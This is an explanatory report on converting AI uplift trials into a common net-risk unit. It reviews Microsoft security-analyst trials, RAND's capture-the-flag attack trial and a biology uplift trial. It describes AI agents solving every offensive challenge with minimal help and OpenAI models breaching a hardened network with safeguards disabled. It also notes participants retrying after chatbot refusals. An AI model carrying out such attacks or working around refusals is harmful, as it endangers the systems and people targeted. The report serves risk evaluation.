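# Converting defender time savings and attacker success rates into a common unit of net risk

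## What defender and attacker trials measure, and why their results cannot be subtracted

AI can help people defend computer systems or attack them, and researchers have run controlled trials of both uses. Trials with defenders mostly report minutes saved on routine work, while trials with attackers mostly report how many people finish a hard task. Working out whether AI makes cyberattacks more or less damaging overall requires converting both results into a common unit of harm.

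### How the trials work

In a randomised trial of AI assistance, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, only one of which is allowed to use an AI system, and give both groups the same tasks. Because chance alone decides who gets the AI, a large enough difference between the groups is evidence that the AI caused it, rather than, say, more motivated people choosing to use the AI.

Researchers often call that difference *uplift*, though they disagree on what the word means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper from RAND, a US research institute, applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for help to people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used it for changes from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison. Weighing attackers against defenders requires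 a broad definition, in which uplift is the change in what people can do because they have AI access, measured against people without it. Under this definition, defenders can have uplift too, and uplift can be negative.

Defender trials mostly concern the security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a field study of about fourteen months at a university centre, where analysts mainly did first-level triage. They reviewed an alert, gathered evidence from security tools and logs, decided whether the activity was harmless or needed escalation, and wrote up the result in a ticket. There is a lot of this work and it is easy to time, which helps explain why trials usually report results in minutes. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured the speed and accuracy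 of 167 professional analysts, with and without a Microsoft AI agent, as they sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious.

Researchers cannot have participants attack real companies, so attacker trials use capture-the-flag exercises. The organisers build a computer system with deliberate weaknesses and hide a short piece of text, the flag, in it. A participant who breaks in far enough to read the flag submits it as proof. Some exercises test a single skill, while others imitate an attack chain, the series of steps an attacker must complete to cause harm: choosing a target, finding a weakness, exploiting it, keeping access, and finally stealing or destroying something. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 157 people, half of them with AI, work on three such chains and compared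 how many in each group reached the end.

### Task, operation and harm

It helps to separate three levels at which anyone could measure the effect of AI on security.

| Level | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on a task | Minutes per alert; share of malicious emails caught | Share of participants who complete an attack chain |
| Operational outcome | Time to contain an intrusion; time to patch a flaw | Number of real systems breached |
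| Harm | Losses that defence prevents | Losses that attacks cause |

Both kinds of trial measure only performance on a task. In Bono's experiment, the researchers already knew which emails were malicious, and an analyst who missed one lost only points. The scoring roughly reflected harm, in that analysts earned four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless email, because missed attacks do more harm than false alarms. But Bono chose that ratio as an incentive and did not measure it. The paper's introduction also states that improvements in analysts' throughput and detection "translate directly into reduced loss". This may well be true, but the trial contains no data on losses to test it.

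The attackers' exercises have the opposite gap, since nobody defends the target. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to the same challenges with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, running models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The completion rates from the human trial, whose participants used 2025 chatbots, are therefore a poor guide to what a novice can do now. But the new result is still the same level of evidence, because even a 100% completion rate against a passive system doesn't show what happens when a security team notices the intruder. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that tests of offence alone omit whatever AI is doing for defenders.

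A gain at one level can easily fail to produce a gain at the next. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a pilot in which AI models looked for flaws in government departments' code. Staff still had to prioritise and review the findings and get the flaws patched, so a department that finds flaws faster but patches at the old pace is about as exposed as before. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly argues that practical obstacles may keep attackers from using a capability often, and that some capabilities lead to far more damage than others, so a test of capability alone cannot measure the risk.

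The same problem is worse in biosecurity. Laws and treaties prevent researchers from testing whether AI helps people make weapons, so they often test harmless substitutes such as culturing low-risk bacteria, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

### Expected annual loss

A result at the level of harm needs a formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, take one from older fields of risk management such as nuclear safety. They multiply how often a harmful sequence of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does. For cyberattacks they split the first term in two, which gives four factors:

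**expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per success**

If 1,000 attackers each make five attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $50,000 of damage per success, there will be an average of 100 successful attacks a year and an expected annual loss of $5 million. The expected loss is an average over the ways the year could go, and a single very large attack can push the actual total far above it. The loss per success is the factor most likely to take such extreme values.

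The chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each step, because an attack chain fails if any necessary step fails. If each of five steps has a 60% chance of success, given success at the steps before it, the whole chain has about an 8% chance. If AI raises one step's chance from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30 percentage points, the chain's chance rises by only about four points, to about 12%.

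*Harm enabled* is the extra expected loss caused by attackers having AI. *Harm averted* is the expected loss prevented by defenders having AI. *Net risk* is harm enabled minus harm averted, for a stated population and period. Suppose the $5 million above is the loss with no AI on either side, and the loss would be $8 million if only attackers had AI and $6 million if both sides had it. Then harm enabled is $3 million, harm averted is $2 million, and net risk is $1 million a year. Harm averted has to be measured from the $8 million, not the original $5 million. A defensive tool may prevent more loss when there are more attacks to stop, so measuring from $5 million could give a net risk that differs from the actual change in loss.

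The completion rate from an attacker trial bears on only one factor, the chance of success. It doesn't measure how many people would attack or what a success would cost the victim. If the researchers also timed their participants, the times would bear on attempts per year, because faster attackers can try again sooner. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack using estimates from experts and language models. They found that AI added to the risk through all four of these factors, and that no single factor was key across the scenarios.

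The time that defenders save is not one of the formula's four terms. It affects the expected loss only if it changes what the defenders do next. An analyst may use the time to investigate an alert that would otherwise have waited, and stop an intrusion, which lowers the chance of success. A team may expel an intruder a day earlier, which lowers the loss per success. But if the employer uses the saved hours to cut staff, it saves wages, which is a real benefit, while the expected loss stays the same.

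Accuracy relates a little more directly to the formula than speed does. When an analyst with AI catches a malicious email that a colleague without it would have missed, that may stop an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Converting this gain into risk still requires knowing what share of missed emails lead to a breach.

### Why 30% and 18 points do not subtract

Two typical results are that AI cuts the time analysts need per alert by 30% and raises the share of novices who complete an attack chain by 18 percentage points. The 30% is a round number somewhat above the 24% in the user study of *ContextBuddy* (2025), an AI assistant for investigating alerts. The 18 points come from Aguirre and colleagues, for the easiest of their three chains, and their estimates for whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

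The attackers' 18-point gain in success rate cannot be subtracted from the defenders' 30% time saving, because the 30% is a share of minutes and the 18 points are a share of people. The 30% is also relative to where the analysts started, while the 18 points are an absolute difference that could mean a rise from 2% to 20% (ten times as many successes) or from 60% to 78% (less than a third more).

In a hypothetical region, 100 novice attackers each make one attempt a year. Without AI, 20 succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. If the result of the exercise carried over exactly to real targets, which is a generous assumption, 38 would succeed with AI. The harm enabled would then be 18 × $10,000, or $180,000 a year.

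The region's analysts handle 20,000 alerts a year at ten minutes each. AI brings this down to seven minutes and frees 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours. Now consider two things the analysts might do with them:

- They spend the hours on paperwork. Harm averted is zero, and net risk is $180,000 a year.
- They look into alerts that nobody had time for, and stop 25 of the 38 attacks. Harm averted is $250,000, and net risk is minus $70,000 a year.

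The trial results are the same in both cases, but AI makes the region worse off in one and better off in the other. The net effect changes from harmful to beneficial at 18 stopped attacks, or one for about every 56 hours saved. Neither trial measures that rate or the number of attackers. With 200 novices instead of 100, the harm enabled doubles, although the uplift per person is the same.

### Who wants a single figure

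An AI laboratory deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether the release would increase total losses. Laboratories currently rely mostly on capability thresholds, which call for certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Murray, Barrett and colleagues object that these thresholds measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself. They want to be able to say, for example, that a test score above a given level implies, with 90% confidence, an expected annual damage of more than $1 billion. Decision-makers could then compare that estimate with a limit. But a release decision also has to account for the model's benefits to defenders, who lose access to it if it is withheld.

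Regulators need a definite limit. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that in aviation, the US regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI has no limit this definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for setting two of its thresholds at "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material. The developer proposes to measure uplift with controlled trials, but it seems hard to choose a threshold well without some idea of how much harm a given amount of uplift leads to.

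A funder of cyber defence could spend the same budget on AI tools for analysts or on faster patching. A figure in minutes saved does not help much in comparing the two, because the funder needs to know the harm averted per dollar.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (June 2026) found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive cyber tasks, or for tracking how those abilities change. So the lack of an agreed method starts with measuring task performance, before any attempt to estimate harm.

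Experts also disagree about which side gains more. Bengio and colleagues left the question open in February 2026, partly because the same ability to find a software flaw helps both the attacker who exploits it and the defender who patches it. The National Academies expect attackers to have the advantage in the near term, because AI readily reduces the number of steps in an attack, while checking alerts and coordinating a response across teams are harder to speed up. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely. Yet Martin adds that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. These are judgements about direction, without estimates of the size of the net risk.

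Estimating net risk from these trials takes several steps. The analyst first extracts comparable figures from the trials and chooses a unit of harm, then puts speed and success on one scale, adjusting for task difficulty. The analyst next estimates separately the harm averted by saved time and the harm enabled by attackers' success, and scales both estimates to the number of defenders and attackers, accounting for which of them use AI. Finally, the analyst subtracts the harm averted from the harm enabled, carrying the uncertainty through, and checks whether the result is credible.

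## Taking comparable figures from the published trials

To convert a trial result into harm, an analyst needs to know how people did without AI (the baseline), how much AI changed that, and how uncertain the estimated change is. They also need to know who took part, how long they had and which models they used, because a result from students with a 2025 chatbot may not apply to professionals with a 2026 agent. Press releases and abstracts usually omit most of this, and the headline number is not the most useful one in several of the trials below.

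### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested one of the company's products, an agent that labels each reported email malicious or harmless and gives a short explanation. The 167 analysts came from outside the company, and each sorted a queue of 25 real emails, five of them malicious. They were randomly assigned to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 saw the emails in that same order, but without the verdicts and without knowing that an AI had chosen the order, which let Bono separate the benefit of sorting the queue from the benefit of the verdicts. Analysts who made an honest effort earned between $35 and $85, depending on their combined speed and accuracy.

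The headline figure, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assumes that the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless and analysts review only the rest. In the trial, analysts reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated what would have happened if they had seen only the flagged ones. About 83% of the gain comes from skipping the emails the agent marks as harmless, and the other 17% from seeing its verdicts and explanations.

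The gain also depends on conditions that differ between companies. Bono's sample was 93 emails reported by Microsoft employees. Of these, 11, or about 12%, were malicious, and the agent classified all 93 correctly. The 6.5-times gain depends on both that share and that perfect accuracy. Bono also calculated a gain of 5.0 times for an agent with 80% *precision* (the share of flagged emails that really are malicious) and 80% *recall* (the share of malicious emails that it flags), which is close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. The gain is 4.0 times if 20% of the mail is malicious, because there is less harmless mail to skip, and 3.1 times with both changes.

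When analysts had to work through the whole queue, those who saw the agent's verdicts took only 11% less time than the control group. A difference at least this large would turn up about 47% of the time even if the agent had no effect on speed (p = 0.47). The analysts who saw verdicts spent longer on malicious emails and somewhat less time on harmless ones, which roughly cancelled out.

The paper's table labels these times as seconds, but they only make sense as minutes. It lists 1.9 for the control group's time per malicious email, 2.4 per harmless email, and 56.9 in a column headed "Full Corpus". Five malicious emails at 1.9 and twenty harmless ones at 2.4 add up to 57.5, so the last column must be the time for the whole queue. Nobody could open a folder of screenshots and attachments and reach a verdict in two seconds. The control group therefore took about 57 minutes, and the group with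 verdicts about 50.

Bono gives no interval for that difference, but we can estimate one roughly from the p-value. If the p-value of 0.47 comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the difference is about 0.72 standard errors. The difference is 6.4 minutes, so the standard error is about 8.9 minutes. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 11 minutes slower with the agent to 24 minutes faster. The trial is therefore compatible with either a large time saving on the full queue or a loss.

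The results for accuracy are mixed too. Control analysts caught 79% of malicious emails, and analysts who saw a perfect agent's verdicts caught 88%. When an 80% accurate agent closes the emails it considers harmless, analysts never see a fifth of the malicious ones. They catch 88% of the rest, or 70% of the total. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono puts the difference from the control group at minus 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.50). False alarms clearly fell. Of the emails that analysts called malicious, 42% were malicious in the control group, compared with 88% in this workflow. This accounts for most of the paper's other headline result, a 77% improvement in a score that combines precision and recall.

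If a team received 1,000 reported emails, 118 of them malicious, Bono's averages imply that analysts without the agent would spend 39 hours on them and catch 93 of the malicious ones. If the 80% accurate agent closed the emails it classified as harmless, the analysts would spend about seven hours and catch 83, or about 88 with the adjustment for experience. The large gain in malicious emails found per minute therefore comes entirely from the time saved.

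The team could have its analysts check the closed mail as well, but they are worse at this once they have seen the agent's verdict. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed it, against 17% of the control group. The analysts would still catch more than half of the agent's mistakes, though Bono takes this result as a reason not to have them check at all, since they mostly agree with the agent anyway. In the example, they would catch about 13 more malicious emails for about 26 more hours of work. This would bring the team to 96 caught in 33 hours, which is close to where it was without the agent.

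The 46% and the 17% may both be too low. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono had to create some by attaching a false verdict and explanation to malicious emails the agent had caught. An email that really fools the agent is probably harder for people to recognise too.

### Other studies of defenders

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), 148 analysts with varying experience investigated two simulated alerts, one about cloud storage and one about failed logins. A randomly chosen half used a tool from Dropzone AI. Dropzone is a paying member of the alliance, an industry association, and published the study jointly with it, but the alliance says that its own staff analysed the data and that Dropzone had no influence on the content. Analysts with the tool were 22% more accurate on one alert and 29% more accurate on the other, and 45% and 61% faster. Analysts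 without it wrote less detailed reports on the second alert than on the first, while those with it kept up their level of detail. AI may therefore help tired analysts, although two alerts are a short test of fatigue.

The alliance's announcement gives the speed gains only as percentages, and "61% faster" can mean two things. If each investigation took 61% less time, an analyst with the tool could do about 2.6 investigations in the time an analyst without it needs for one. If analysts with the tool completed 61% more investigations per hour, the figure is 1.6. Without the minutes each group took, it is unclear which number to use.

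Microsoft's trials go back to 2023. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for security work, on 149 novices and then on 147 professionals. Participants investigated a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud, answered questions about what the attackers had done and how to respond, and wrote a summary of an incident. Professionals with Copilot were 23% faster overall, and novices were 26% faster. But professionals were 26% slower on the shortest of the four tasks, perhaps because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

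Baselines are available for accuracy. Novices with Copilot scored 35% higher than those without it, while professionals with Copilot scored only 7% higher. Out of 15 points, novices scored 7.2 without Copilot and 9.7 with it, and professionals scored 9.1 without it and 9.7 with it. The large percentage gain for novices therefore reflects their low baseline, and the two groups scored nearly the same with Copilot.

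To calculate the speed figures, Edelman and colleagues estimated how long the control group would have needed to reach the Copilot group's accuracy, then compared Copilot users' times with that estimate. Comparing actual finishing times would have been unfair to Copilot because many novices without it gave up and guessed, which is quick. Novices without Copilot finished only 5 minutes later than those with it, yet Copilot users believed that it had saved them 38 minutes. Estimates of how many staff hours a tool frees could therefore differ greatly depending on whether they use modelled times, measured times or users' impressions, which is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask analysts how much time AI saves them.

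Even the headline figure for a single trial can vary. In slides dated May, Microsoft (2024) reports that the 149 novices were 44% more accurate, not 35%. The 44% probably comes from an earlier draft, since the January paper says the novice results were revised after the rules for excluding participants changed.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) describes a similar trial, run for Microsoft with 181 freelancers. The tasks were ordinary IT administration, such as finding out why a user could not sign in, so they are only partly about security. With Copilot, scores rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 11, and participants needed 30% less time for the same accuracy. However, everyone could use other tools, and a quarter of the control group said they had used another AI, mostly ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured the benefit of Copilot over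 whatever people already use. The uplift from AI as a whole is probably larger.

These tests all used simulated or old material. Two observational studies, also from Microsoft, cover live work by comparing organisations that chose to adopt Copilot with others that didn't. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) uses records from more than 150 organisations, 89 of them adopters. In the third month after adoption, adopters resolved incidents in 30% less time, a saving of about 17 minutes per incident from a baseline of 58 minutes.

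This comes closest to the operational outcomes that matter for risk, but it is weak evidence. The difference was significant only in the third month, and then only barely (p = 0.049). The 95% interval, calculated backwards as before, runs from almost no saving to somewhere between 50% and 60%. Organisations that adopt a new tool early may also be improving in other ways, such as by hiring, and the study can't fully separate these from the effect of AI.

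*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) measured four other outcomes: the number of alerts per incident, how often teams had to reopen incidents, the time to classify an alert about a possible data leak, and the time to resolve conflicts between device policies. All four were better among adopters, but the paper again warns that unmeasured differences between organisations could explain this. These results make it more plausible that Copilot helps in practice, but they don't confirm the 30%, because the paper didn't repeat that measurement with more organisations.

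### RAND's attack trial and retest

On the attacking side, the largest human trial here is by Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants, who varied in skill, had eight hours to work on attack chains that involved moving through networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half could use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

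The 18-point gain on the easiest chain was for novices. Technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity, gained 5 points. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and completion rates don't measure partial progress, so there is very little to compare on those chains.

RAND's summary reports the 18-point gain without a confidence interval or the two groups' completion rates, so the baseline is unknown. The trial's size still allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. Suppose half of the participants were novices, so that about 39 had AI and 39 did not, and 38% of those with AI finished, compared with 20% of those without. The 95% interval for the difference would then run from about −2 to +38 points. It would be almost the same if the rates were 78% and 60%. An 18-point gain is therefore compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large,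 which fits RAND's finding that the gains were generally not statistically significant.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. These figures also leave out everyone who failed. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't make the people who finish alike. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have failed, they would probably be slower than the rest and lower the AI group's average speed, making 2.2 an underestimate. The eight-hour limit also distorts the comparison because it removes the slowest people from both groups.

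AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. A paid participant who gets stuck early may give up for the day, whereas someone determined to rob a company may keep going without encouragement. If motivation explains much of the 18-point gain, AI would help committed criminals less than it helped the people in the trial, although it might also persuade more people to try.

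The models also had their normal safeguards. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused at some point, and of those, 40% needed at least three further attempts. The trial therefore measures the help people get from public chatbots. The uplift would probably be higher for attackers who use a model without safeguards.

In the retest by Sperisen and colleagues, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The agent used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

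This was not a randomised trial with groups of participants, so it gives no uplift or interval in the usual sense. But the human trial gives a baseline close to zero for the harder chains. Someone with no expertise who can install Claude Code has gone from almost no chance of completing these chains in eight hours with the chatbots of August 2025 to a very good chance of completing them in one hour with the agents of April 2026. The cost and time may be slightly too low, since one model used what a different model had already done to the target. Part of the change comes from the form of the tool, because an agent carries out the attack itself, while a chatbot needs a person to understand its advice and type the commands.

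AI has become considerably better at this since April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports on a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the public may not get the same performance. No people took part, so there is no baseline for how many could do it without AI.

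### A biology trial with a full set of figures

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly everything that a conversion needs. The research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. All could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Two of the funders, the charity Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, each had a person on the advisory board. These two people were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

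The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result does not show that AI made no difference, because the interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI making success more than two and a half times as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the far lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

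They then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that so few people had finished. Its results suggest that AI makes people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The abstract gives this number, but it is for a single task. For completing all three core tasks, which is closer to what an attacker needs, the estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. With a baseline of 6.6%, that means a success rate of 8.7% with AI, with a plausible range of 4.6% to 15.5%.

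The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and people with AI succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates just misses statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, it is significant (80% against 63%). But having AI may have affected who kept attending, so the figures for all participants are safer to use. As in RAND's trial, AI also helped people get further through the steps even where it didn't help them finish.

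Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the need for hands-on skill that a chatbot can't teach is at most part of the explanation for this result. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and at RAND, they reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to pick the right fragments from a list, which they could do on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials had ordered the right ones. But many had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from the AI. Only 29 used the right fragments and a method that could work, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

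If 41% of all 60 had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose the wrong fragments may also have been worse at the practical work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial today could well find a larger uplift, so Hong and colleagues' result should always be labelled "mid-2025".

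*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology problems when they had AI, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This headline figure is easy to misuse because, as the blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out, accuracy was 5% without AI and 17% with it. The gain is still large, but most answers were wrong in both groups.

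The 4.16 doesn't match those rates either, because 17% is only 3.4 times 5%. It fits better as a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. That ratio is about 3.9 with the rounded rates, and rounding could explain the remaining difference. Multiplying the 5% baseline by 4.16 would give 21% and overstate the gain from AI by about a third.

### What to carry into a conversion

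The table has the figures that a conversion could start from. Asterisks mark approximate intervals that follow from the published p-values.

| Study | People | Task | Time limit | Outcome | Without AI | Effect of AI | 95% interval | Date of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 108 professional analysts | Sort 25 reported emails | None stated | Time for whole queue | 57 minutes | 11% less | 42% less to 19% more* | 2025 |
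| Bono | Same | Same, with an 80% accurate agent closing harmless mail | None stated | Malicious emails caught | 79% | −4 points | −16 to +8 points* | 2025 |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 analysts | Investigate two simulated alerts | Not in announcement | Speed | Not in announcement | 45% and 61% faster | Not in announcement | Mid-2025 |
| Edelman and colleagues | 147 professionals | Analyse simulated attacks | None stated | Score out of 15 | 9.1 | +0.7 points | 0 to +1.3 points* | Late 2023 |
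| Edelman and colleagues | 149 novices | Same | None stated | Score out of 15 | 7.2 | +2.5 points | Not given (p < 0.01) | October 2023 |
| Bono and Xu | 181 freelancers | IT administration | About two hours expected | Score out of 11 | 5.2, some with other AI | +1.8 points | Not given (p < 0.01) | 2024 |
| Bono, Grana and Xu | Over 150 organisations | Live incidents | None | Time to resolve, third month | 58 minutes | 30% less | About 0% to 50–60% less* | 2024 |
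| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices among 157 people | Easiest attack chain | 8 hours | Share who complete it | Not in summary | +18 points | Not in summary | Mid-2025 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Technical participants | Same | 8 hours | Share who complete it | Not in summary | +5 points | Not in summary | Mid-2025 |
| Sperisen and colleagues | AI agent, little human help | All of RAND's challenges | None stated; under 1 hour each | Challenges solved | Near zero on harder chains | All solved | None | April 2026 |
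| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 156 hours | Share who complete all three | 6.6% | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 times | Mid-2025 |

The attacker rows mostly count the people who finish, largely because the attackers' tasks are hard enough for many people to fail.

A company selling the tool ran or co-published each of the defender studies. That doesn't make the results wrong. Microsoft's researchers reported that Copilot slowed professionals down on one task and that users greatly overestimated the time it saved, which a company that only wanted advertising would have left out. But vendors choose which tasks to test, and Edelman and colleagues say their tasks were closely linked to what Copilot can do. Governments, AI developers and charities concerned about misuse funded much of the attacker research, and they have different reasons for choosing tasks. If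 these choices make defenders' gains look larger than they would be in ordinary work, a conversion that takes both sets of results at face value will understate net risk.

A conversion should use a trial's baseline and interval, not its headline result, and keep the date with them. In the biology trial, about 66 of every 1,000 people attempting the three core tasks without AI would succeed. With AI, the point estimate is 14 fewer successes per 1,000, and the interval runs from 50 fewer to 107 more. If each success could do great harm, the possibility of 107 more matters far more than the point estimate. An analyst who reads only that there was no significant difference will record zero extra successes and miss that possibility.

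Where a baseline is missing, as in RAND's summary and the alliance's "61% faster", it is better to run the conversion with several plausible values than to rely on a single guess. The missing number matters little if the result barely changes across those values, but is worth looking for if the result changes a lot.

The date of the AI used matters most when comparing the two sides. The newest defender trials in the table used AI from 2025, and some used AI from 2023, while the evidence on attackers includes agents from April 2026 and, with AISI's test, models from late 2026. Comparing the latest result from each side will make attackers seem to have pulled ahead, partly because researchers have tested them with newer models. Defenders can use newer models too, but none of these trials measures how much they gain from them. These figures allow a fair but rough comparison for 2025. A comparison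 for late 2026 has to assume the defenders' figures.

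## Choosing the unit: money, incidents, deaths or labour

Harm enabled and harm averted need a common unit. The formula for expected annual loss uses money, but an analyst could also measure successful attacks, deaths, hours of work or the cost of carrying out an attack. Each unit leaves something out, so the choice can change the estimate of net risk.

| Unit | What it captures | What it leaves out | When to choose it |
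|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss in money | How often attacks succeed and what they cost | Deaths, lost privacy and other harms without a market price | Cybercrime for profit; decisions about budgets |
| Successful attacks per year | How often attacks succeed | How much damage each one does | One type of attack on similar victims |
| Deaths, or years of healthy life lost | Harm to people's health | Economic damage | Biological attacks; cyberattacks on hospitals |
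| Hours of skilled labour | Work that AI saves on either side | What anyone does with the time | Staffing decisions; as a step towards another unit |
| Attacker's cost per attack | How much easier AI makes an attack | Victims' losses; how many more attacks follow | Deciding which step of an attack to defend |

### Counting attacks or adding up losses

A count of successful attacks is closest to what attacker trials measure, and it needs no prices. It is a fair guide to harm if the victims are similar, but companies' losses vary widely. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Companies with less than $2 billion in revenue made 98% of them, but the other 2% accounted for over half of the costs (Carrier Management, 2025). The average claim from a large company therefore cost at least 49 times as much as the average claim from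 a smaller one. If AI helped defenders stop 40 average attacks on smaller companies and helped attackers succeed in one more average attack on a large company, there would be 39 fewer successful attacks but more damage.

Money avoids this problem, but it requires a figure for the loss per successful attack, and the available figures differ widely. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), which uses public records of incidents, puts the median loss at almost $3 million, up from $190,000 about 15 years earlier. IBM's average for 2026 is about $5 million. But only 1.3% of the claims that NetDiligence sorted by size reached $5 million. Part of the gap probably exists because small incidents lead to insurance claims more often than to news reports, and because insurance doesn't cover every cost.

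Calculating expected loss also requires the mean loss per attack rather than the median. If a few attacks cause most of the damage, multiplying the number of attacks by the median loss would leave out most of it.

### Deaths and years of life

For biological attacks, the main harm is to people's health. Counting deaths is simple, but it gives the death of a 30-year-old the same weight as the death of an 85-year-old. Medical researchers often count years of life instead, as Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues (2011) do in *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*. Quality-adjusted life years also count a year in poor health as less than a full year.

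Trial results are hard to convert into any of these units. The last step in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues was producing a virus in a laboratory. To turn its success rates into deaths, an analyst would have to make assumptions about how many people would try this with a dangerous virus, whether they could release it, and how far it would spread.

Some attacks can cause both financial losses and deaths, such as ransomware that delays treatment in a hospital. An analyst can report the two totals separately, which is enough if AI raises both or lowers both. If AI raises one and lowers the other, someone has to assign a monetary value to a death, as governments do when they assess safety rules.

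### Labour and the attacker's costs

Hours of work are a poor common unit, even though both kinds of trial can record them. Subtracting one side's hours from the other's assumes that an hour saved by an attacker does as much harm as an hour saved by a defender prevents. That assumption can fail because an attacker who saves ten hours writing malware can use it against a thousand companies.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a related unit, the attacker's costs, in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They argue that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of attack steps that used to be slow or need rare skills. High costs have limited complex attacks to well-funded groups, so lower costs could let many more people carry them out. They compare their approach to measuring inflation, because it takes a basket of typical attacks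 and tracks how AI changes the cost of each step.

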